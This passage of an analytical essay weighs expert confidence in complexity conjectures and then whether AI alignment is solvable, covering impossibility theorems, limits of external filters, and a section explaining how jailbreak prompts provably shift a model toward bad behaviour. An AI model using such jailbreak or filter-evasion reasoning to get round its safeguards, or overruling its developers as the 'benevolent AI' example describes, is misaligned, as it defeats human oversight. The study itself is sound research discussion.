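Matrix multiplication is the best recent example. If multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps, ω cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Aaronson did not share his colleagues' extreme confidence that ω is exactly 2, but only because he saw no strong argument either way.

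Volker Strassen lowered the known upper bound on ω from 3 to 2.807 in 1969, and by 1990 it was 2.376. It then fell by less than 0.005 in 34 years. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed that a broad family of the methods behind these records could not get below about 2.3. Researchers had proposed several conjectures that would imply ω = 2, but later work had ruled out some of those routes. Someone who looked only at this record might reasonably have given ω = 2 an even chance. The extreme confidence seems to have come from the lack of a proof that ω is above 2, and from how natural 2 looks as an answer.

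OpenAI lowered the upper bound on ω to 2.25 on 6 October 2026. On 25 October, Gasarch wrote that 2.25 was pretty enough to be the true answer, and that he would believe it was if nobody improved the bound within 23 days. Nobody did, and on 24 November OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. His reasoning gave the right answer here, but prettiness has a poor record as evidence, though it may help in choosing a conjecture. The number 2 is at least as pretty as 9/4, and so were 1.5 for the travelling salesman problem and n log n for multiplying whole numbers.

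Whole-number multiplication allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of belief. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that some algorithm multiplies n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, and that none is fundamentally faster. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven proved in 2019 that such an algorithm exists. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the claim that none is faster, with an algorithm that takes n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, where κ is 2⁻⁸². Others have since raised κ to about 2⁻¹⁴.

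### Scoring Williams's list

Most of these beliefs have no number attached. The main exception is *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, in which Ryan Williams gave percentages for a list of open claims. Fortnow was already criticising it in February 2018. Four of its entries now have answers, and all four turned out false:

| Claim | Williams's credence | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
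|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| SETH | 25% | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| NSETH | 15% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| L ≠ RL | 5% | 0.003 | 0.05 |

NSETH is a still stronger version of SETH, under which even checking a certificate that a list of conditions has no solution takes nearly 2ⁿ steps. OpenAI's algorithm refutes it as well, because a record of the algorithm's run is such a certificate. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. RL is the class it can solve with that much memory if it can also toss coins. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI proved in October that L and RL are equal.

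Williams's average Brier penalty is 0.14 and his average logarithmic penalty is 0.43, compared with 0.25 and 0.69 for someone who answered 50% to everything. But these averages overstate his accuracy, because NSETH implies SETH and SETH implies ETH, so if ETH is false, the other two must be false. He had given that joint outcome a 30% chance. If we count it once and treat L = RL as independent of it, his total logarithmic penalty is 1.26, barely better than the 1.39 for giving each an even chance. Someone who agreed with him about L and RL but had given ETH 90% would have a total of 2.35.

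Williams did much better than the conventional view on SETH. In *MIT Complexity Theorist*, an interview with Peterman recorded before the refutation, he said he had spent years trying to refute it. Every attempt failed, but the failures led him to results on other problems, so his belief that SETH was false would have been useful to him even if SETH were true. He said others believed SETH because it implied that many textbook algorithms are the best possible, which was a "convenient worldview". That convenience was a good reason to study SETH but not evidence that it was true.

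Williams puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 80%, which he raised from 75% after Aaronson objected. He argues that researchers keep finding surprisingly fast algorithms, whereas proofs that a problem is hard nearly always confirm what everyone expected. Fortnow replied in 2018 that the remaining 20% for P = NP should be close to zero, and that people who argue from past surprises are cherry-picking. He compared this to expecting your lottery ticket to win because other tickets have won. He added that complexity theory had seen no major surprise since the early 1990s. That changed with a major surprise in October 2026, but his point about cherry-picking still holds.

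Some of Williams's other figures are even less conventional, such as his 80% for NEXP = coNEXP. This equality means roughly that in an exponential-time version of NP, "no" answers have certificates just as "yes" answers do. His reason is nearly a proof. If you know how many inputs of a given length have the answer "yes", you can certify a "no" by listing that many other inputs, each with its certificate. Williams thinks it may be possible to work out the count within the same limits, though this is still open. His argument is a different kind of reason from the failure to find an algorithm.

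A Stack Exchange user quotes Williams warning that his numbers were "nothing too rigorous" and that the order of the claims mattered more. The four outcomes cannot test that order because none of the claims turned out to be true.

### What separated sound confidence from unsound

The sound beliefs mostly came with some account of why the claim should be true. Lagrange had found why the methods for solving lower-degree equations fail at degree 5, Weil and Deligne had proved relatives of the Riemann hypothesis, and Khot and his colleagues had proved a version of Unique Games with a weaker percentage. For multiplication, 3SUM and APSP, experts relied mainly on the failure to find faster algorithms, and for ω = 2, they relied mainly on the failure to prove it impossible.

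Many consequences or coincidences do not amount to independent evidence. ETH had many of both and was still false. The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis was better because it came from different parts of mathematics.

Effort to refute a claim is harder to assess. Pak argued in a 2020 blog post, *What if they are all wrong?*, that mathematicians should spend more time trying to disprove conjectures, and four years later he helped to refute one. The unit distance conjecture might well have been refuted sooner if more people had followed this advice. But Williams, a leading expert, tried for years to refute SETH without success, although it was false. A serious but failed attempt to refute a claim is better evidence for it than no attempt, but a few people can explore only a small part of the space of algorithms. A levelling-off in the records is not much better evidence, since the records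 for both 3-SAT and matrix multiplication had levelled off long before October 2026.

The size of the error matters as well. Several of the refuted impossibility claims put the limit at an exact place, and the algorithms that refuted them went only slightly past it:

| Problem | Supposed limit | What an algorithm achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, where detours are never shorter | 1.5 times the shortest tour | 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶ times |
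| 3SUM | n² steps | n^1.9992 |
| APSP | n³ steps | n^2.9995 |
| Multiplying whole numbers | n log n steps | n(log n)^0.99995 |

The weaker claim that 3SUM needs more than n^1.5 steps has not been refuted so far, and Gasarch now suggests it as the new conjecture. P ≠ NP also has a wide margin, because refuting it would take a polynomial-time algorithm for problems whose best known algorithms take far longer. The record of conjectures about exact limits is therefore a poor guide to how often broad claims fail. It would be a better guide to a claim such as "no method does better than the present one". Kolmogorov's conjecture shows that a conjectured limit can also be wrong by a large margin.

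### Why these cases do not give a base rate

Gasarch counts himself "1-for-4" on 3SUM, APSP, ETH and Unique Games. If he had given each of them 90%, his total logarithmic penalty would be 7.0, against 2.8 for someone who gave each 50%. But the four cases are far from a fair sample, so they do not refute the argument against having no opinion in Barak (2012). *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, his paper, argues that ignoring all evidence short of proof does not help anyone find the truth.

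Until recently, nearly the only way to settle a claim that a problem is hard was to refute it by finding a fast algorithm. An algorithm could refute ETH, for example, but a proof of ETH would also have had to settle P versus NP. So even if half of all such claims were true, most of those settled by October 2026 would be false. This bias may now be shrinking, since OpenAI's lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, show that AI models can also prove some things impossible.

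The conjectures that AI models cannot settle may also be true more often, or less often, than the ones they can. People remember reversals, but almost nobody collects the expected results, so Fortnow's lottery comparison applies to the cases above as much as to those he was criticising.

A list written in advance, such as Williams's, avoids the bias towards memorable cases but not the bias towards claims that an algorithm can settle. Gasarch's notes avoid less bias than they seem to, because although he wrote them two years before the refutations, he published them only afterwards and might never have done so if 3SUM, APSP and ETH had still been open.

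## What kind of claim "alignment is solvable" is

An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in subexponential but more than polynomial time would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis and leave P ≠ NP open, because P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for the problem. Nobody has stated "alignment is solvable in principle" precisely enough to show what it rules out, so people who argue about it often have different claims in mind.

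### Three readings

P = NP means that there exists an algorithm that, for every input, finds the right answer in polynomial time. "Alignment is solvable" has the same logical form, but its meaning depends on what is supposed to exist and which cases it has to work for.

| Reading | Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | There exists one procedure that, for every possible AI system, correctly reports whether it is safe | Such a procedure, with a proof that it is never wrong | For every candidate procedure, a system that it gets wrong |
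| Middle | There exists a method people could use such that every superhuman system it produces acts as intended indefinitely | A method, with a demonstration that its results last | For every candidate method, a system and a time at which it fails |
| Weak | There exists at least one possible superhuman system that acts as intended | One example, or an argument that there must be one | A reason why every possible superhuman system goes wrong |

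The names are a little misleading, because the strong reading does not imply the other two. Even if every superhuman system were dangerous, a perfect checker could exist, and it would reject all of them. The middle reading does imply the weak one, since a method that works produces at least one system that acts as intended.

The order of "there exists" and "for every" matters too. The strong reading is demanding because it requires a single procedure that gives the right answer about every AI system. If it required only that, for every system, there exists some procedure that gives the right answer about it, it would be trivially true, because a program that always prints "safe" is right about any safe system and one that always prints "unsafe" is right about any other.

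Observation alone cannot prove the middle reading. A system that has behaved well for ten years might fail in the eleventh, and its failure would rule out only the method used to build it. "Indefinitely" is also a very high standard. At a constant 0.1% risk of failure a year, a system has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000. To have a good chance of lasting forever, its risk of failure has to keep falling. If the risk were 2% in the first century and halved every century after that, the total risk would never reach 4%.

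All three readings need a definition of "safe" or "as intended". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that there isn't a good one, because people's intentions conflict, change over time and may change in response to the AI itself. He imagines an AI system in 2000 inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By the standards of the time, the system would have done what people wanted. But if transformers later caused great harm, anyone judging by consequences would have to call it misaligned. A precise claim therefore has to specify in advance whose intentions count, and at what time. This is a reason to distrust vague versions of the claim, but not to think that every precise version is false.

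### Rice's theorem and the universal checker

Most of the formal impossibility arguments go back to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose that some program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of H's output, running forever if the output is "stops" and stopping if the output is "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so no such H exists.

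*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses the halting problem to show that no checker can tell of every program whether it would cause harm. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so a checker that worked on every program could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

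Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and some do not. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it computes the function that adds 1 to a number.

The strong reading is therefore false, and this is as certain as anything in mathematics. But people can still prove that particular programs do what they should. In the same example, even a beginner can write a program that adds 1 and prove that it does. The theorem rules out a checker that works on every possible program, including programs written to defeat it, which developers do not have to run. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no general method can determine whether a program will behave like a calculator either, yet people still make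 reliable calculators.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply that people could choose to build only systems they can verify. They answered that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as train schedulers, whereas a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as input. This fairly describes today's verification tools, but it does not follow from Rice's theorem. An emulator, a program that imitates a whole computer, can run any program. A proof can still show that nothing it runs will ever send an email, because the emulator has no instruction for sending one.

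Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty impossibility results that bear on AI and sort them by whether they come from limits on deduction, on learning from data, on telling similar systems apart, on having several desirable properties at once, or on computing power. They conclude that the results about deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. This holds for a checker that must handle every system, but a guarantee is possible for a single program written along with its proof, relative to a stated definition of "secure". Some people who cite the paper are less cautious than Brcic and Yampolskiy, whose table marks the proof that AI is uncontrollable as holding only "under degenerate conditions".

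*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build verifiable systems. It starts with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and a finite set of ways to combine them that provably preserve it. Every system built this way is aligned, and there are infinitely many of them. An ordinary neural network also always halts, because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so in principle one could check its answer to every input. This is impractical because even inputs of only 38 characters, at eight bits each, would give 2³⁰⁴ cases to check.

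They also suggest a less demanding design, in which a judging program inspects each output and replaces anything it rejects with a harmless default. The system then provably never produces an output that the judge rejects. But nearly all the difficulty now lies in building the judge, which would have to recognise harmful plans that may be cleverer than anything its designers could think of. The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) noted in an earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, that the guarantee fails when someone runs the model in a loop as an agent, unless the number of steps has a fixed limit.

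### Systems that rewrite themselves

A verified system might not stay verified if it can change its own code. Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. It uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program and its successor have the same safety status.

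This sounds like a refutation of the middle reading, but one of the theorem's assumptions is that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A developer would want a rule that never does this, for example one that accepts a change only together with a proof that safety survives it. The theorem does not apply to such rules. (They have difficulties of their own. By a theorem of Martin Löb, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, so a program that trusts its successor's proofs may have to rely on something it cannot prove.)

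Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that safety can be certified to last only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. That does not follow, even for rules that sometimes ruin a safe program. Let "safe" mean always giving an answer, and take the rule "add 1 to every answer, unless the answer to input 0 is 0, in which case never answer again". This rule ruins any safe program that answers 0 to input 0. If you start with the program that adds 1 to its input, the next version adds 2, the one after that adds 3, and so on. No two versions compute the same thing, and a short induction shows that all of them are safe. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the result doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

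In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) go further and conclude from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable. They reason that a sufficiently general system will behave in ways that no procedure can predict. But behaviour can be unpredictable without being bad, as the emulator shows. They propose letting AI systems with different goals hold each other in check, and they tested how easily chatbots change one another's opinions in ten ethical debates. These debates provide no evidence that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable.

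### How hard checking is

Other results concern how long checking takes, and Großmann collects several of them. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, and Ayushi Agarwal proved in 2026 that the same kind of hardness applies to alignment properties. Großmann notes that these results describe the worst case. Ordinary cases can still be easy, as they are with sudoku, and a developer can choose a network that is easy to check.

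Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs without looking inside it. They constructed models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and found settings in which filtering the outputs is also infeasible. This is a problem for the judging program in the design by Melo and colleagues if the judge is much weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment has to be part of the intelligent system itself. A capable system with good judgment is more or less what people mean by an aligned one, so the result counts against external filtering as a way to achieve alignment, but not against alignment being solvable.

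Their proof also depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, all of which would be false if P = NP. The result therefore doesn't justify more confidence in the barrier than in those assumptions. Anyone who uses it to argue that alignment is impossible is relying on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP.

Großmann also argues that being nearly safe may not be enough. A system that fails once in a billion uses will fail about once a day if people use it a billion times a day. That rate is tolerable if each failure is a rude answer, but not if each is a catastrophe. Researchers working on a programme called Guaranteed Safe AI hope to put provable limits on such risks by combining a model of the world, a definition of safety and a program that checks the system against both. Großmann replies that the guarantee would be only as good as the model of the world. That seems right, and it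 means that mathematics alone can't prove the middle reading, because part of the claim is about the physical world.

### Prompts that bring out bad behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on one family of methods. It describes a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, with a small weight α on the bad one. A prompt in effect updates these weights. Each sentence that the bad component would be more likely to produce than the good one multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by a Bayes factor.

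Suppose α is one in a billion, and a user adds sentences that are each twice as probable coming from the bad writer. After 30 sentences the odds are about even, and after 40 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad writer. A smaller α only means the user needs a longer prompt. Wolf and colleagues also prove, with some extra assumptions, that a protective instruction at the start of the conversation can only delay this, and that choosing the best of several answers doesn't prevent it either.

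The theorem does not apply if training removes a behaviour altogether, so that α is zero. No prompt can then bring the behaviour back. Language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability, but the proof also requires the bad writer to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes, and to keep behaving badly. A model might instead become more resistant as a conversation becomes more sinister, in which case a long prompt would not work. Whether training can produce such a model is an empirical question.

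Capping the length of prompts also offers limited protection. If the longest allowed prompt has 1,000 sentences and each can double the odds, α would have to be below about 1 in 10³⁰¹ for the cap to work. Experiments by Wolf and colleagues tentatively suggest that training on human feedback makes the bad behaviour more distinct, which would let shorter prompts trigger it. Großmann cites a similar argument from 2025 that an attacker can more easily swap good and bad in a model that separates them more sharply.

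Such prompts, called *jailbreaks*, are common enough that the theorem probably describes something real. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) extends this line of work to the usual deployed system, where training makes bad behaviour less likely without eliminating it and filters of limited power surround the model. These results do not cover a method that does eliminate bad behaviour, or a system that talks only to people who are not trying to corrupt it, so they count against the middle reading only for current types of method.

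### Drift over centuries

Forrest Landry has an argument aimed directly at the word "indefinitely", which Remmelt Ellen has written up in several versions. It concerns AI that no longer needs people, because it runs the mines, factories and power stations that make its own parts. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. The parts wear out, so the system must keep replacing them, and both hardware and software change along the way.
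2. Some changes happen to affect the surroundings in ways that help the changed parts to last or multiply. Those changes spread, whether or not anyone intended them.
3. The conditions that suit machines differ from the ones people need. Electronics tolerate far more heat, cold and pressure than a human body does, and making them takes extreme conditions.
4. The system can detect and correct only a small fraction of its physical effects, so it cannot stop this process, and the Earth eventually becomes uninhabitable for people.

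Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

Critics reply that an aligned system would foresee the danger and design itself to resist it. Copying errors, at least, are easy to control. A 256-bit checksum, a short code computed from the data, misses a random error about once in 2²⁵⁶ times, so selection would have almost no accidental changes to act on. Ellen answers that this protects only the lowest level, because a checksum can show that a file is an exact copy but not that its effects in the world are still the ones people wanted. A system that keeps learning also changes itself on purpose, and a checksum doesn't guard against those changes.

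That answer is good, but the fourth step still has a gap. All control is incomplete. A thermostat responds to almost nothing that happens in a room, but it still keeps the room warm because the effects it doesn't respond to mostly cancel out or stay small. Landry and Ellen have to show that a system needs more control than it can have, and they have not calculated either amount. Ellen acknowledges this when he describes what a full argument would have to compare.

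Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply only to self-sufficient systems that run for centuries. It would not apply to a system that acts as intended for twenty years and then shuts down, or to one that depends on people for spare parts. It is the most direct challenge to the middle reading as stated, but it would be much weaker if that reading said "for fifty years" instead of "indefinitely".

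### Predicting a mind more capable than your own

Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that alignment depends on prediction, because knowing that a system is aligned means knowing roughly what it will do. They then suggest that nobody can predict a sufficiently intelligent system:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the results of its own deliberation before it deliberates.
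2. If a procedure could predict whether such a system will act safely, the procedure would have to be simpler than the system, and the system could run it on itself.
3. It would then know in advance the result of deliberating about whether to do something harmful, which contradicts the first premise. So there is no such procedure.

The weak point is the first premise. It is plausible for the exact result of a deliberation but not for every fact about the result. A chess program must finish its search to determine its exact move, but the move is certain in advance to be legal, because the program considers only legal moves. Safety is more like legality than like the exact move. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would answer that nobody knows how to build a learning system that considers only acceptable actions, since training may give it goals other than the intended ones. That is true at present,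 but the argument was supposed to show that nobody could ever build one.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the argument rules out only certainty, since people can predict many of their own decisions with high probability, such as not having ice cream for dinner. They cite the good regulator theorem against probabilistic prediction. Under this theorem, a controller must contain a model of whatever it controls, so a controller for a superhuman AI might be just as dangerous as the AI. But Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the theorem is about the best possible controllers, and a controller can be good enough without being one of them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to have a proof, and they say their argument should not discourage anyone from working on AI safety.

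### A table of acceptable actions

Solvability is easiest to defend on the weak reading. Suppose that in every situation a system could meet, at least one possible action is acceptable, even if that action is doing nothing. Then there is a table that lists an acceptable action for every situation, and a machine that follows the table never does anything unacceptable. Suppose also that in many situations, such as a request to prove a difficult theorem, some acceptable action is one no human would have found. If the table lists those actions, the machine is also superhuman. If the inputs have a limited length, the table is finite and a program can contain it.

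Actions that are harmless individually can be harmful together, so each "situation" has to include everything the system has done before. With this change, the argument comes close to proving the weak reading as a mathematical claim. It fails only if some situations have no acceptable action, or if "acceptable" has no definite meaning, as Großmann suspects.

The weak reading needs more than the existence of an acceptable table if it is a claim about machines that could physically exist. A table for 300-bit inputs would need 2³⁰⁰ rows, far more than anyone could store, so the system has to be a much smaller program that behaves like the table. Most tables have no such program, for the same reason that most ways of labelling inputs have no fast algorithm, and nobody has shown that any acceptable table has one.

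*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes this worry more precise with a theorem that safe policies have "measure zero", which means roughly that a policy picked at random would almost never be safe. That doesn't by itself make safe policies hard to find, because developers don't pick policies at random. Whole numbers have measure zero among the real numbers but are easy to find. Similarly, almost no program picked at random would sort a list correctly, yet programmers routinely write programs that do. The difficulty of finding a safe policy depends on how well training guides the search, which is one of the main things alignment researchers disagree about.

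### What the pessimists concede

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, writes in his long list of reasons to expect disaster, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He worries that researchers have to succeed without the textbook, on the first attempt that matters, because a serious failure would leave nobody to try again.

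He compares this to neural networks, which for decades used a complicated function called the sigmoid at each unit. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, works far better. Someone who knew only the sigmoid might have concluded that very deep networks were impossible to train.

A person who expects catastrophe has no obvious motive to exaggerate alignment's chances, so it is some evidence that he does not think alignment is impossible. But this is only testimony, and he gives no argument that the textbook's simple ideas exist. He also sets a low bar, since he would accept a system that performs some enormous feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Großmann asks for reliable guarantees across open-ended conditions, so the two could agree on every fact about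 AI and still disagree about whether alignment is solvable.

One premise on Yudkowsky's list supports solvability. He holds that intelligence can in principle serve any compact goal, meaning one with a short enough description. He uses this to argue that a very capable AI need not be kind. If the premise is true, a very capable AI could also have the goal of doing what its developers intend, if that goal is compact. Human values as a whole may not be compact. "Carry out this task, then stop, and don't kill anyone" seems more likely to be, although people have found it surprisingly hard to write even simple instructions without loopholes.

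### Minds that already care about others

People are intelligent, and many of them care about others, so general intelligence and concern for others can go together. A commenter on the forum post *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* offers this as an "existence proof" and adds that most people would not exterminate everyone else if they had the power. More specifically, parents are far more capable than their infants and usually use that advantage to protect them.

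The post objects that limits on people's power restrain them more than alignment does. Countries usually declare independence once they are able to, and companies do what they can get away with. Many rulers with few limits on their power have behaved terribly, which supports the objection. But not all of them did, and the weak reading needs only one good example.

A harder problem is that no human is superhuman. The same commenter mentions brain emulations, hypothetical computer copies of a particular person's brain. A copy of a kind and level-headed person, run a thousand times faster, would do in a day what takes the original almost three years. It would be superhuman in at least one respect, and it would start out with the original's concern for others. Nobody knows whether that concern would survive centuries of experience and enormous power, and Landry's worry about drift applies here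 too.

Caring about people is also different from doing what they intend. Parents often overrule their children, and a benevolent AI might overrule its developers. This would fail the definition of alignment used here, even if everyone was glad of it afterwards. Human kindness also came from natural selection rather than design. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet people use contraception, so an optimisation process can produce minds that want something other than what it selected for. In this case, some of what they want is good for others.

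Any mind that is kind would be evidence that kind minds are possible, but it would not show how to make one. People have always raised children, for example, but no known upbringing reliably produces a kind adult.

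## Forming a credence about alignment by the same steps

Of the three readings of "alignment is solvable", the strong one is false and the weak one is probably true. Most of the doubt is about the middle one, that there is a method for which every superhuman system it produces acts as intended indefinitely. A mathematician assessing an open claim like this would ask what the experts think, then look at counts, related results, how long people have searched, and past cases.

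### Olah's chart

Chris Olah's chart has a scale of difficulty with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP and impossible. Curves above the scale show how much weight different groups give to each level. Only the last mark concerns whether alignment is solvable in principle. Someone who puts a tenth of their curve at "impossible" has a 90% credence that alignment is solvable, wherever the rest of the curve lies. Anthropic's curve peaks between steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near "impossible".

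Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the chart in November 2025 to explain why he was still worried. He thought current models were pretty well aligned. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour they could easily detect, he wrote, the problem would be at the trivial or steam-engine level, and he expected them to solve it. But people could still check those models' work by reading it, so nobody had yet needed to oversee a system too clever for people to judge. He considered the Apollo level very possible. He was "somewhat skeptical" of the P vs NP level, though he thought the difficulty could come close to it, and he gave no figure for "impossible".

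One commenter replied that alignment was probably much harder than P versus NP, which at least has a possible line of attack. Another thought alignment was on track, because developers can learn from their mistakes and each aligned model can help align a slightly more capable one. Hubinger had also written that choosing between the values that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would reach after long reflection and those of a median human would be a close call. Yudkowsky replied that the model had come "not more than one millionth" of the way to matching the human. When two people who have thought about alignment for years disagree this much about one model, averaging their opinions won't produce a useful credence.

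Some of the disagreement is about the scale itself. "As hard as the steam engine" could mean that alignment takes as much work, or that it is the same kind of problem. In early 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong used chatbots to make rough estimates of the work. By these estimates, making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. Mathematicians have put only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP, which would place it below the steam engine if the scale measured work. The writer concluded that beyond Apollo the scale measures how much a problem depends on a new idea that more people and money can't readily produce. The writer expected alignment to fall between the steam engine and Apollo unless it needs such an idea.

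Another critic of Hubinger pointed out that people can fail disastrously even at an easy problem. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall. A similar oversight in a superhuman AI might leave nobody to correct it. The critic put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods that work on weaker systems carry over to superhuman ones.

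### What surveys ask

A survey could supply the headcount that the chart lacks, but AI researchers have mostly answered questions about risk. The best-known survey is from 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who expect catastrophe.

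Other surveys have asked AI researchers about their worries and their views on policy. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that existential threats are not their main concern about AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI.

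None of these questions is about whether a method of alignment exists, and the answers can't be converted into a credence that one does. A researcher may see little risk without thinking alignment is solvable. Some of the experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that AI systems have no real goals and that a conflict with human goals is therefore implausible with current designs. Someone who holds this view has no particular reason to consider whether such a conflict could be resolved.

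High estimates of risk are just as ambiguous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe and Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. Yampolskiy has collected impossibility results about AI, so his figure probably reflects a belief that nobody can control it. Hubinger is also worried, but he doubts that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reports that he confirmed a former colleague's account of how frightened AI developers are, and that Anthropic has admitted to an extinction risk above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, whose work on heuristic arguments is meant to help with alignment, sees a "meaningful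 risk" of losing control of AI very soon.

Experts also think the risk depends heavily on speed. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they expected rapid progress to bring about five times the risk of a deadly AI-related catastrophe that slow progress would. On those figures, four-fifths of the risk in the rapid scenario would be absent from the slow one. Whether a method exists can't depend on how fast anyone works, so most of that risk seems to come from something else, such as too little time to find the method or put it to use. (The slow scenario may also contain fewer systems that need aligning.)

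The closest thing to a question about solvability is in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, which reports a 2021 survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. It asked about the risk from humanity not doing enough technical safety research, and about the risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Someone convinced that alignment is impossible should give a low answer to the first question, because more research wouldn't help, and a high answer to the second. The medians were 20% and 30%. That fits a group who mostly thought research could help, but the ten-point difference doesn't measure belief in impossibility, because the second risk also includes cases such as a developer ignoring a method that research had already found.

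Expert opinion is therefore less useful as evidence about alignment than about P versus NP. Gasarch's polls at least showed which side complexity theorists were on, but no comparable poll exists for the middle reading.

### Looking for something to count

A heuristic count needs many nearly independent chances. The middle reading contains both "there exists a method" and "every system", so one can count either methods or systems, and the two counts give conflicting results.

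Suppose that each of 300 possible alignment methods has a 1% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 95%. Now suppose that systems built with one of these methods will face a million situations, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of going badly wrong in each. We would then expect ten failures, and if failures are independent, the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. This kind of calculation can therefore lead to optimism or pessimism, depending on whether one counts methods or failures.

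Neither set of chances is close to independent. All 300 methods might need people to judge work they can't understand. If there is a 40% chance that this obstacle defeats every method, the credence that some method works can't exceed 60%, however long the list. Failures are linked too. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a single flaw could affect every copy and a sound design could protect them all. The number of separate chances might be close to one, as it is for the thousands of NP-complete problems.

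The same problem affects the evidence that a particular system is safe. If five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in alignment research are correlated, because the studies share assumptions, the AI agents running them share weights and training data, and the human researchers share biases. If there is even a 5% chance that all five tests share a blind spot that hides the flaw, the chance of missing it is above 5%.

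A count also needs a starting distribution. For primes, the prime number theorem gives one, but nothing similar is known for the goals that training produces. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models researchers who can enforce strong guarantees about an AI system, and finds that catastrophic outcomes are still possible. The paper acknowledges that this shows only that some dangerous goals satisfy the guarantees. Someone would have to specify the distribution from which training draws its goals to estimate how likely those dangerous goals are.

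So this step mostly fails. Counting could still help with a narrower question, such as how often a given network produces a certain output, which ARC is trying to estimate.

### What present models can show

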